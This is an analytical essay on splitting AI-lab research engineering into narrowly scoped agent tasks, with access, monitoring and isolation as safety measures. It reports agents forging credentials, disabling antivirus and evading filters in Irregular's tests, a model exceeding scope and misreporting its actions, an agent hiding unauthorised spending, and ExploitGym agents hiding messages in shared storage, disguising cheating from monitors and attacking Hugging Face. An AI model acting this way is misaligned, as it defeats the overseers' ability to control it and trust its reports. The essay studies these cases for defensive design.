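A record of every run shows how many settings the agent tried. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a result is the best of 100 or the only one. The agent shouldn't write this record. In *Athanor* (2026), a system for automated post-training research, separate services run the evaluations and keep the records outside the agents' workspace. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar loop that also records crashes and failures. To catch a fault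 like the linter's, the record should include a checksum of the file that actually ran. The programmer in the O'Reilly article estimates that such a check takes three lines of code.

Locking the scoring code prevents an agent from changing its own score, as agents have done in kernel tests. MLS-Bench also restricts the agent to the component under study, fixes settings such as training length, limits model size and requires several seeds where scores are noisy. None of these measures would stop an agent from extracting labels through permitted submissions.

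Independent reruns catch the most, if the agent doesn't run them or choose the seeds. Bertran and colleagues gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning method, at most 128 tokens long, and asked it to reproduce the result. It matched none of the 38 inflated results and all but 6 of the other 64. Rerunning the original code is weaker evidence of whether an idea works. *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that code chosen for its high score beat new implementations of the same idea by about 0.4 points of accuracy, though a few tasks accounted for much of that advantage.

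The laboratory can also state its decision rule before the sweep starts, including the number of settings, the number of reruns and the smallest gain that counts. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures the noise between seeds, then credits only gains of at least two standard deviations. In the example above, that threshold would be 0.02. About two of the 100 equally good settings would pass it on a single run, so the laboratory should apply it to the average of the reruns. The threshold would also usually reject a real improvement of 0.01. Such a rule is more useful for the final claim than for every step of the search, because Hu and Tang found that stricter rules for accepting each change did not improve the end result of whole runs.

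These remedies take little time when a run lasts five minutes, but no laboratory will repeat a three-month run to check a learning rate. Laboratories have to extrapolate from smaller runs. MLS-Bench uses a reduced experiment only if it ranks the known methods in the same order as the published results. A laboratory could similarly check that its small runs rank old settings in the same order as earlier large runs did. A match would give some reason to trust the small runs' ranking of new settings, but would not prove it correct.

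Rerunning the winners never reveals a good method that an agent has discarded. If an agent implements a promising idea badly, by accident or on purpose, the locked scoring code will correctly report a poor result, and so will any rerun. To check the idea, another agent would have to write its own version. In a plain sweep, a laboratory can avoid this problem by letting the agent supply only a list of values, which a trusted script tests. The agent could still leave out the best value, but it couldn't sabotage the test of any value on the list. It also couldn't change the model's design or training method, as it can in Karpathy's loop.

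## How much of the work divides into such pieces

Kernels, loader repairs and sweeps are easy to hand out partly because an engineer has already separated them from a larger job, by deciding that this kernel is the slow one or that the learning rate deserves another look. The argument for splitting the work needs more than that. Its first premise is that most of the valuable work in machine-learning research engineering divides into pieces, which could mean any of the following:

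- a person looking back over a finished job could divide it into nearly separate parts;
- a person could divide it that way before it starts;
- agents working on the parts would together be almost as fast as one agent doing the whole job.

Showing that a project could have been divided is easiest after it is finished, but that doesn't help a laboratory that has to write instructions before it knows what the work will involve.

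### Rooms, modules and tokenizers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave the classic account of why people can divide some systems into parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if the parts inside each unit affect one another strongly while the units affect one another only weakly. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the heat is uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, but the rooms take days to even out. An engineer predicting temperatures over the next hour can study one room and ignore the others, and over a week she needs to know only each room's average temperature.

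Simon also told a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to assemble a watch in one sitting, because it falls apart if he stops. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then joins them. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Tempus finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora finishes nine out of ten units. MAKER had the same advantage when it gave each agent one move of the disk puzzle.

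Ten years later, the computer scientist David Parnas asked where a programmer should draw the boundaries. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) compares two designs for a small program that makes an alphabetical index. The obvious design has one module for each step, such as reading the lines and sorting them. But every module then depends on how the program stores the lines in memory, so changing the storage means rewriting nearly all of them. Parnas preferred to give each module one decision that might change and hide that decision from the others. In his design, a programmer can change the storage by editing one module.

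Machine learning weakens this protection. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google called the problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes all its inputs, so when an engineer changes one, training gives the others different weights. The rule also applies to settings and data selection. Even when a module's code is hidden from other modules, a change in its output can alter any model that learns from that output.

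A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is a good example. Its code fits Parnas's advice perfectly, because it turns text into numbers and no other program depends on how it does so. Suppose an engineer replaces a tokenizer that averages four characters per token with one that has a larger vocabulary and averages five.

| | Old tokenizer | New tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Different tokens in the vocabulary | 50,000 | 130,000 |
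| Weights in the model's token table, at 4,096 per token | 205 million | 532 million |
| Text needed for a run of 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion characters | 50 trillion characters |
| Tokens in an answer of 2,000 characters | 500 | 400 |
| Loss per token | 2.00 | 2.40 |
| Loss per character | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With the new tokenizer, the people who prepare the data have to find a quarter more text or repeat some of it. The balance between code and prose also shifts if the tokenizer shortens one more than the other. The kernels for the last layer have to handle a table of a different size. The new model looks worse than the old one when compared by loss per token, although it predicts text slightly better. Old checkpoints are incompatible with the new tokenizer, and the company has to reconsider what it charges per token.

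An agent told to "replace the tokenizer" could pass a test of whether the new one splits text and rejoins it correctly, but most of the work would remain, spread over several teams.

### Dividing a job in hindsight

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, offer an exact way to ask whether a finished job comes apart. They treat the record of an agent's work as a graph with one point for each step. A later step depends on an earlier one if removing the earlier step from the agent's history would make the later action noticeably worse:

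Q(action | history without the earlier step) < Q(action | full history) − δ

Here Q is the expected result and δ is a threshold that rules out trivial effects. Some links are bridges, meaning that cutting one splits the graph into two unconnected parts. The parts left after cutting every bridge are the natural subtasks.

Dividing a job at its bridges reduces how much agents have to read, because an agent rereads its history at each step. If a job has 100 steps of equal length, a single agent reads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 steps' worth of history. If a bridge joins the end of the first half to the start of the second, two agents can read 1,225 each, and the second reads another 50 because it keeps one result from the first half in view at every step. The total is 2,500, about half as much. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a bridge never increases the amount of reading if the whole record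 is known. Their calculation doesn't include methods that shorten an agent's history.

Code work had fewer bridges than other work. Yuan and colleagues show only one record of each kind in detail. In the one from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs, many steps depended on results from much earlier, while in the one from a benchmark of everyday tasks, most steps depended only on the steps just before them. The count of bridges probably understates how far code work divides in hindsight, because two halves joined by two thin links have no bridge between them, though Simon would have called them nearly decomposable.

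Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such work divides almost perfectly, because a laboratory could share out hundreds of similar repairs, with a separate test for each.

### Dividing it in advance

Nobody has the finished graph while a job is under way, so whoever divides the job has to guess where the bridges will be. Yuan and colleagues measured how well several systems guessed on the everyday tasks, which have about three bridges each. Their own method, SAIGE, scored 0.66 with one of the two models they tested, on a scale where 1 means that every predicted cut was right and none was missed. That is a moderate score on the work that divides most easily. Unnecessary cuts appeared to do more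 harm than missed ones, because they could leave an agent waiting for information that never came.

One job involved building the game Doom for an unusual processor, which a supplied program simulated. The job stalled because the plan didn't mention that the build configuration depended on the simulator's memory layout. Neither agent had this information, so the build agent kept adjusting settings that had nothing to do with the failure, and the testing agent kept requesting new builds.

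Claude's search for the fault that crashed Anthropic's training jobs would have been just as hard to plan. In hindsight the work divides into stages, and once someone had a list of suspect settings, separate agents could have tested one each. But before the search began, the fault might have been in the network, the data or the hardware, and a list of settings would have been useless if the cause had been a broken cable.

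Researchers described their work similarly before agents could do much of it. Owen (2024) interviewed eight of them for Epoch AI in *Automation of AI R&D*. He sorted their work into types such as planning, writing prototypes, debugging and analysing results, but the researchers constantly moved back and forth between these. A bug in a prototype might lead to a new hypothesis and a small experiment to test it, and the result might change the original plan. One participant expected about five rounds of debugging when implementing a fairly complex method. The participants' 2024 forecasts are out of date, but better agents do not by themselves remove these loops.

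Two of Owen's participants also doubted that a researcher could hand over the implementation without losing understanding. One said that writing the code yourself, and seeing every decision it requires, is part of doing research on something new. Splitting the work can therefore reduce a researcher's understanding in a way that a count of finished subtasks doesn't measure, although the researcher can recover some of it by reading the agent's code and notes.

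Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, uses the term "dark matter" for the part of a large project that fits no task category. He thinks the main obstacle to full automation is research taste, which nobody really knows how to train. But he also lists jobs that agents could take over separately and that would greatly speed up researchers, including running experiments, checking code for bugs and reporting when a run goes wrong. His list also includes learning what a researcher wants by working with her over time, but this is not a bounded subtask, because the agent gets better by accumulating context.

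According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automatic classifier judged success and estimated the length of each task, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. The post does not distinguish between interventions that supplied a missing fact and those that corrected a mistake, but in both cases the agent needed more than its original instructions to finish. Longer and more complex tasks needed more steering, which is a reason to make the pieces small.

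Anthropic's figures look better. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, and a session counted as successful only if the user did not have to correct Claude. However, another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and the engineers chose what to delegate. A successful session may also include many small decisions that the agent made alone, with wide access. A high success rate on open-ended tasks is therefore evidence that agents can manage without a plan, but not that anyone could have written the plan beforehand.

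### The line between engineering and research

A laboratory might avoid the problem by giving agents the engineering and keeping the research decisions for people. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both. The research questions came from two papers by human researchers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but not yet made public. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs to answer each question. The original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

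The agents did all the engineering. They repaired GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. People patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they did not help with the experiments. Before the trial, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

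Both papers still failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests on small datasets that they had selected or made up themselves. When automatic reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and carried on. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

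This is good evidence that agents can do research engineering without being good researchers, but weaker evidence that a laboratory can separate engineering from research decisions before the work starts. The agents' worst decisions were about how much data makes a fair test and whether a negative result is conclusive, and those questions came up in the middle of the engineering. A laboratory that wants people to decide them has to stop the work and ask, perhaps several times a day. Each agent in the study also had the whole project rather than a bounded piece of it.

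The study can't settle how large the difficult part is, because it included only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-defined measure. Anthropic says most progress is incremental. Engineers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, a large share of the work suits agents. But what breaks includes the crash on the cluster, so engineers can't always divide incremental work in advance.

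Anthropic also describes daily research as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next. It tested its models on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a direction that proved unhelpful, showing them the work up to that point and asking for the next step. A Claude judge that knew how each session had ended rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Better suggestions would let an agent make more consecutive decisions alone, but each decision would still depend on the previous result.

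### Whether the speed survives

Most comparisons of single agents with teams measure success rates and the amount of text that models process, and not hours of work. They are still informative, because a team that fails more often has to do more of the work again. Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing ways of splitting work and with SAIGE, which starts a helper only when it finds a likely bridge during the job. No team had more than four agents. These are the scores with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

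| Type of work | One agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line jobs | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| Writing a software library from a description | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| Everyday tasks | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

Splitting improved results on most of the work that has little to do with code and worsened them on both kinds of programming. SAIGE nearly eliminated the loss, largely because it leaves a job whole when it finds no good way to split it. On the command-line jobs, it still read about 13% more text than the single agent and solved slightly fewer of them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the other model in the study, SAIGE's score on everyday tasks fell from 71.8 with up to four agents to 64.0 with up to six.

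The team also tried deciding how to divide the work before it began, which is closer to what a safety-minded laboratory would do. The score fell from 55.2 to 55.0 on research reports and from 71.8 to 68.9 on everyday tasks, which are more varied. They did not run this test on code.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found a sharper contrast across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents can look into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. On planning in a game, where each step limits the next, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than one agent. Extra agents also tended to hurt performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. All arrangements had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team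 had less computing than an agent working alone. A laboratory willing to pay for more computing would probably lose less performance by using a team.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that picked the best arrangement for 87% of the cases set aside for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. A laboratory can therefore tell in advance which kinds of job are worth splitting, even if it can't tell how well a split will work or exactly where to make it.

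Two coding studies tested conditions closer to a laboratory's shared codebase. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents that each built one feature did worse than one agent that built both, and on 46 tasks the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of requests either to one agent or to two agents working at the same time. When the two changes had to fit together, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 86% with one agent to 57% with two. When the requests called for conflicting edits to the same code, it fell from 62% to 16%. Agents that took turns succeeded on about half of the pairs, but taking turns loses the time that parallel work would save.

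Mediratta and colleagues selected pairs of requests that interact, and in the basic trial neither agent knew about the other. Their figures therefore measure how much damage an overlooked connection does, but not how often one occurs. A competent integrator would see many of the connections beforehand and could give both requests to the same agent.

Laboratories also have a commercial incentive to use larger pieces. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written skills comes close to the performance of a team of agents, with much less text and delay. Some of the safety a laboratory gains by splitting the work would therefore require more computing and time.

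The parts that nobody can hand out limit the total gain as well. Suppose agents take over a share f of a project and do it s times as fast, while describing, checking and joining the pieces adds a fraction o of the original time. The project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + o)

If agents take 60% of the work and do it ten times as fast, the project goes 2.2 times as fast with no overhead, and 1.5 times as fast with an overhead of 20% of the original project time. Even infinitely fast agents with no overhead would make the project only 2.5 times as fast. This is a version of Amdahl's law from computing. Anthropic says the law already applies to its own organisation, where human code review has become a bottleneck.

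An interpretability researcher's revised estimate suggests how f can change within one project. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* predicted that better software for agents could speed up the author's work by 3 to 5 times even if the models stopped improving. Much of that work was short sweeps on toy models. Two months later, after the project had moved to real models, the author cut the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. Jobs now took more than three hours, the measures were less clear, and more time went into thinking about which variants made sense. One person's guess is weak evidence about other laboratories, but frontier work has more in common with the later stage of that project than with the toy models.

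### Rewriting the code so that it divides

Laboratories could reply that much of this difficulty comes from how they wrote their code, and that they could write it differently. Parnas's index program was hard to change in one design and easy to change in the other, although both produced the same index. Such a redesign also takes far less work now that agents can help. Anthropic reports that its staff already use Claude for code cleanup they had put off for years.

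Some redesigns would clearly help. If a laboratory recorded every setting of every job and let an agent start a small, isolated copy of a crashed job, then checking whether the crash still happens without a particular setting would be a bounded subtask with a clear answer. An engineer or a more trusted agent would still choose what to test. Writing down the exact form of the data passed between two modules would also prevent many of the mismatches that Mediratta and colleagues observed.

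The library-writing results in Yuan and colleagues' study give reason not to expect too much from splitting the work. The benchmark takes its tasks from real Python libraries with modular designs, yet the existing ways of splitting the work lowered the scores. The agents had only a description and had to work out the modules themselves, so a laboratory that first set the boundaries between modules might do better. But setting those boundaries is a large part of the design work, and whoever does it has to consider the whole library.

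Parnas's method also depends on guessing which decisions will change, and research often changes the ones that everyone took for granted. A laboratory might firmly separate the data loader from the training code. If a researcher then wants to choose the model's next documents based on its current errors, she has to change both or give up the experiment. No boundary in the code would have contained the effects of the new tokenizer, because they spread through what the model learned.

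The redesign itself is a poor candidate for splitting. Whoever does it has to read most of the codebase and change much of it, and every later training run depends on the result.

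## The context a piece needs, and the access that comes with it

An agent that redesigns a codebase has to read most of it. Premise 3 of the argument for splitting the work is that an agent can do each smaller task with narrow access and little context. Engineers often give an agent more access and context than a task needs, because a single step grants several things at once. For example, an ordinary account on the cluster lets an agent read the logs, restart jobs and work out what the company is training.

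A laboratory could decide separately about information (what the agent can read), permissions (what it can change or start) and purpose (what it knows about how the finished work will be used). For example, a laboratory might test each new model for dangerous abilities and ask an agent to find out why the test has become slow.

| What the agent gets | How it helps | What harm it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
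| Information: the test's code, logs and questions | The agent can find the slow step | It could leak the questions, which would make the test useless |
| Permission to edit and rerun the test | It can try a repair and measure the result | It could change the scores |
| Purpose: the scores help decide whether the company releases the model | It knows not to save time by dropping rare but dangerous cases | It knows which scores are worth falsifying |

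The agent might need only the code and a record of how long each step took, while an engineer tries out the repair. The engineer could also give the agent a plain rule such as "keep every case" instead of explaining what the test is for, but would have to think of that rule first.

### Least privilege and need to know

The principle of least privilege goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their reasons hold even if everyone means well. The main one is that least privilege limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the ways powerful programs can interfere with one another, and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

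The same paper recommends starting with no access and adding what the job requires. If an engineer forgets to grant something, the system refuses a legitimate request and the worker soon complains. If she instead starts with full access and lists what to forbid, anything she forgets to list stays open, perhaps unnoticed.

Need-to-know applies the idea to information. Governments withhold information that officials don't need for their jobs because, as InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms* puts it, they can't communicate what they don't know. A laboratory can revoke a person's permissions but can't make them forget what they learned. It can come close with an AI agent, because ending a session erases what that copy of the model learned, unless the copy wrote it down somewhere.

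Saltzer and Schroeder also define *confinement*, which means letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing them. A sealed container is meant to provide this. If it works, an agent can read sensitive logs with little risk of a leak, although the code or report it returns could still contain sensitive data.

Both rules assume that someone knows what the job requires. An engineer can list the requirements for a kernel in a minute, but she could have listed them for the crashing training jobs at Anthropic only after Claude had found the cause.

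### What the machine operators at Los Alamos learned

During the Second World War, the American laboratory at Los Alamos used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how an atomic bomb would explode. The Army staffed the machines with young men who had a talent for engineering, and told them nothing about what the numbers meant. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that when he took charge of the group, it had solved three problems in nine months.

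J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got special permission from the security staff for Feynman to explain the work in a lecture. The operators then improved the method, invented several of the programs and worked at night without supervision. They solved nine problems in three months, which Feynman calls "nearly ten times as fast".

By his figures, the group's output rose ninefold, from one problem every three months to three a month. But in the same account, a colleague puts the later output at nearly two problems a month, about six times the old rate. Patty Templeton, writing for the laboratory's research centre, reports that each calculation had taken three months and came to take less than three weeks, making the work more than four times as fast.

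The lecture also coincided with other changes. The group began running two or three problems at once on cards of different colours, which raises output without making any single problem faster. According to an official history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's publishing office, this idea was Feynman's, so the lecture didn't lead the operators to think of it. The group also got a new manager, because its previous head, Stanley Frankel, had stopped supervising anyone while he was busy making a machine print tables of arctangents. The lecture probably helped a good deal, but nobody can say how much of the increase it caused.

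Some of what the operators gained should carry over to AI agents. They now knew that a higher pressure meant a bigger release of energy, so they could judge whether a result made sense. They also noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighbouring cards in the next cycle, so when they found a mistake, they recalculated about ten cards around it and left the other forty alone. A worker who knows only that he has to cube a number and pass it on is unlikely to think of that. The excitement of helping to win a war probably helped too, but it has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

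The operators learned the purpose of their work from the lecture but gained no new permissions, so an employer can explain the purpose of a task without granting more permissions.

Secrecy was dangerous at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that purified uranium for the bomb. The Army had not told most of the staff what the uranium was for. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited, he saw workers wheeling around a tank of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle purified uranium the same way. The Army knew how much purified uranium a bomb needed and had assumed the plant would never hold that much. But water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a hundredth of that amount could start a deadly reaction in solution. Richard Feynman later found stacks of boxes in two rooms on either side of the same wall. Someone checking one room at a time would miss that the stacks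 were close together.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give a plant's staff safety rules without explaining the physics behind them. Feynman replied that people can't obey rules unless they understand how the thing works, and the colonel agreed after thinking for five minutes. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations, and redesigned the plant. A laboratory that gives people rules instead of telling them what their work is for runs the same risk as the Army did, because the rules cover only the dangers their author has thought of.

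Openness also increased the damage a spy could do. Feynman borrowed a car from his friend Klaus Fuchs, a fellow physicist, and later learned that Fuchs had been using it to carry secrets to a Soviet contact. Fuchs needed much of what he knew for his own job, so a stricter need-to-know rule would have limited the damage but not prevented it.

Need-to-know restrictions on an AI agent work better for details than for the general purpose of its work. A capable model can often guess from the code that a kernel belongs to a language model or that a filter removes duplicates, but it can't guess a password, the location of the weights, or which of forty similar runs will become the next product.

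### Bounded instructions and bounded agents

An agent is bounded only if its permissions stop it from doing anything outside its task, however hard it tries. Instructions alone don't do this, just as a plumber given a master key and a note that reads "flat 12 only" can still open every door.

The security company Irregular tested what agents do when an obstacle blocks a narrow task. Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026) describes a simulated company, MegaCorp, with real servers and software. Its agents ran on publicly available models from Google, X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability’*. They had three office jobs:

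- Two agents had to fetch a document from the company's wiki, and the wiki refused access. The lead agent would not accept this as a reason to stop, and its partner forged an administrator's credentials and got the document.
- A backup agent had to download a file, which turned out to be malware. When the antivirus program blocked it, the agent found an administrator's password on the server and used it to switch the program off.
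- Two agents had to turn internal documents into social media posts. After a filter blocked a post that contained a password, they disguised the password so that the filter missed it. One of them had refused at first, and the other had talked it round.

Irregular found such behaviour in "a meaningful fraction of runs" and describes the set-up as a proof of concept in its full report. The tests show that ordinary tasks can lead to break-ins, but we can infer little from them about how often this happens at real companies. Irregular also stresses that nobody prompted the agents to attack anything. That is fair for the wiki and backup server tests, but in the third test a malicious user had asked for a post containing the password.

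Information can give an agent access beyond its listed permissions. The backup agent was permitted to read some files and download others, but one of the files contained an administrator's password. Being able to read that file was nearly equivalent to having administrator access, and a list of the agent's permissions would not have shown this. A laboratory should find and remove any passwords in logs or scripts before letting an agent read them. The agents that wrote social media posts did not need the passwords in their documents either, and removing those passwords would have prevented the agents from leaking them.

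Irregular blames the behaviour partly on features that companies want. Agents finish more tasks when they have general tools, freedom to choose their methods, and instructions to find a way past errors. The same features make an agent more likely to treat a refusal as a problem to solve.

OpenAI met this conflict in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October 2026 release it shelved in late September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It sometimes went beyond its task without checking back, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used outside tools even when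 this could be unsafe. The model had also become better at finishing difficult work. Jain said that the right balance between persistence and staying in scope remains hard to find.

More careful wording doesn't reliably solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, in simulated security exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in some exercises the instructions said anything not listed was out of scope, but the model sometimes attacked unlisted simulated targets. In some cases it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautions that the model may have suspected a simulation. Even so, a fixed scope doesn't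 show that a subtask needs little trust if only the instructions fix that scope.

An agent's own report is poor evidence that it stayed within its task. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. As with sweeps, the laboratory needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent doesn't write.

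### Separate sandboxes with a shared service

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and had to break into one program through one named weakness. OpenAI intended to keep the agents completely apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of those joined a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

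Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The sandboxes shared only an internal store from which agents fetched software packages. Agents discovered they could leave notes there for others, and within a week they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

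Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least common mechanism*, discussed in *Security Design Principles* (2012), covers this danger too. It advises designers to share as little as possible between users, because anything shared may carry information from one to another. Among 1,200 agents, a single store that all of them can read and write connects all 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs. Closing nine out of ten such stores would leave every pair connected.

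Once the agents could talk to each other, each one's narrow context no longer limited what the group knew. They divided up the work, shared their findings, and reached goals that Wijk and colleagues think a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though these were likely to ruin their own tasks.

The agents' knowledge of how OpenAI would score them also made matters worse. Between 30% and 40% of the ExploitGym tasks are impossible by the permitted route, and OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent. In the interview *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), one of the investigators explains that agents had a working way to cheat on any task within four hours of the first message. But they had read the paper that describes the test and wrongly concluded that an AI would check their records for cheating, so they spent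 the next five days looking for ways to disguise the cheating. That effort led them to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the scoring worked.

A laboratory should therefore distinguish between what a result is for and how it will be scored. Knowing what a result is for can help an agent notice a bad one, as it did at Los Alamos, while knowing the scoring method mostly helps an agent fool the scorer, as the kernel writers did when they could see the range of the test values. But an agent that knows the rules may still break them. Many agents that joined the attack had written in their reasoning that it was out of scope and unethical.

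Agents have fewer reasons to break out during ordinary engineering than during a hacking test with safeguards turned off. About 95% of the agents in the attack also ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. But ordinary work does include some impossible tasks, such as writing a kernel that is faster than the GPU's memory allows. An agent has less reason to look for a workaround if it can report, without penalty, that a task is impossible.

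The investigation was limited because its three investigators had six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they studied and could redact non-public information. They say that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Losing one channel does not isolate agents for long if others remain. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff dealing with a server failure had earlier wiped a message board they did not know existed, and that agents had another within two days. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network rules. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for more than two hours after that.

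A laboratory can close the gap in the package store by giving each agent its own read-only copy of the packages it needs. This takes storage and upkeep, and an agent that needs another package has to wait for someone to add it.

### What narrower access costs

A laboratory can issue credentials that cover one action and then expire. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes its writer's test of an office assistant that could file requests for access. When a tester mentioned a deadline and an absent manager, the assistant tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends requiring an approval that covers one exact request, expires if unused, and comes from something the agent can't operate, such as a fingerprint reader. Any change to the request would need a new approval.

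Commercial products already work in a similar way. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* describes a gateway that holds a company's real passwords and gives agents short-lived tokens that each work for a single tool. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* reports that OpenAI's payment service, announced in November 2026, hides the user's card details from the agent and requires the user to approve every purchase. Both articles describe designs, and neither is evidence of how well the controls withstand an agent that tries to get past them.

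One approval per purchase is a small nuisance, but engineering can require many more approvals. Suppose an agent needs two hours to find a fault, running 40 trials of three minutes each. If an engineer has to approve every trial and takes ten minutes to respond, the search takes eight hours and 40 minutes. She could approve all 40 at once if the agent could list them in advance, but each trial usually depends on the result of the one before.

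Expiry also protects less against software than against people. A model with 500 billion two-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which an agent could copy in 100 seconds over a connection of ten gigabytes a second. A credential that lasts an hour gives it plenty of time, so limiting what a credential opens matters more than limiting how long it lasts.

Made-up data can replace confidential files, as in loader repairs, but only for faults that an engineer knows how to imitate. For other faults, a trusted party could read the full records and write a summary for the agent. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on summaries because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, often failed to highlight the most important findings, and made errors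 that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. But they could not have done the work in the time available without the model.

A summary for one bounded subtask would be much shorter and easier to check. But its author has to read everything, so someone still needs access almost as broad as the integrator's. The author also has to know what is relevant. Before Claude found the debugging flag that was crashing Anthropic's jobs, a summary of the cluster's settings would probably have left the flag out.

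Finally, a laboratory can start a fresh copy of the model for each piece of work, so that no copy builds up knowledge of the whole. If each of 20 pieces needs 15 minutes of background reading, the fresh copies read for five hours in total, compared with 15 minutes for a single agent. The copies can read at the same time, so the repeated reading mostly adds computation rather than delay. Fresh copies also lack the small lessons that a continuing agent picks up, such as which test fails at random.

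Fresh copies are separate only if they can't leave notes for one another in shared storage. They also have the same weights, and so the same tendencies. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the Hugging Face attack accelerated, more than 90% quickly joined it.

### When narrow context is enough

Narrow context works when someone can write down what the agent needs before it starts, and when the agent can test its work on a copy.

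| Job | Information | Permissions | Purpose worth explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel | The operation, table sizes and type of GPU | One file and one test machine | How much accuracy matters |
| Repair a known loader fault | The loader's code and made-up documents | Editing a copy of the code | What the loader should deliver |
| Choose values for a sweep | Earlier results | Submitting a list for a trusted script to run | Which decision the result will inform |
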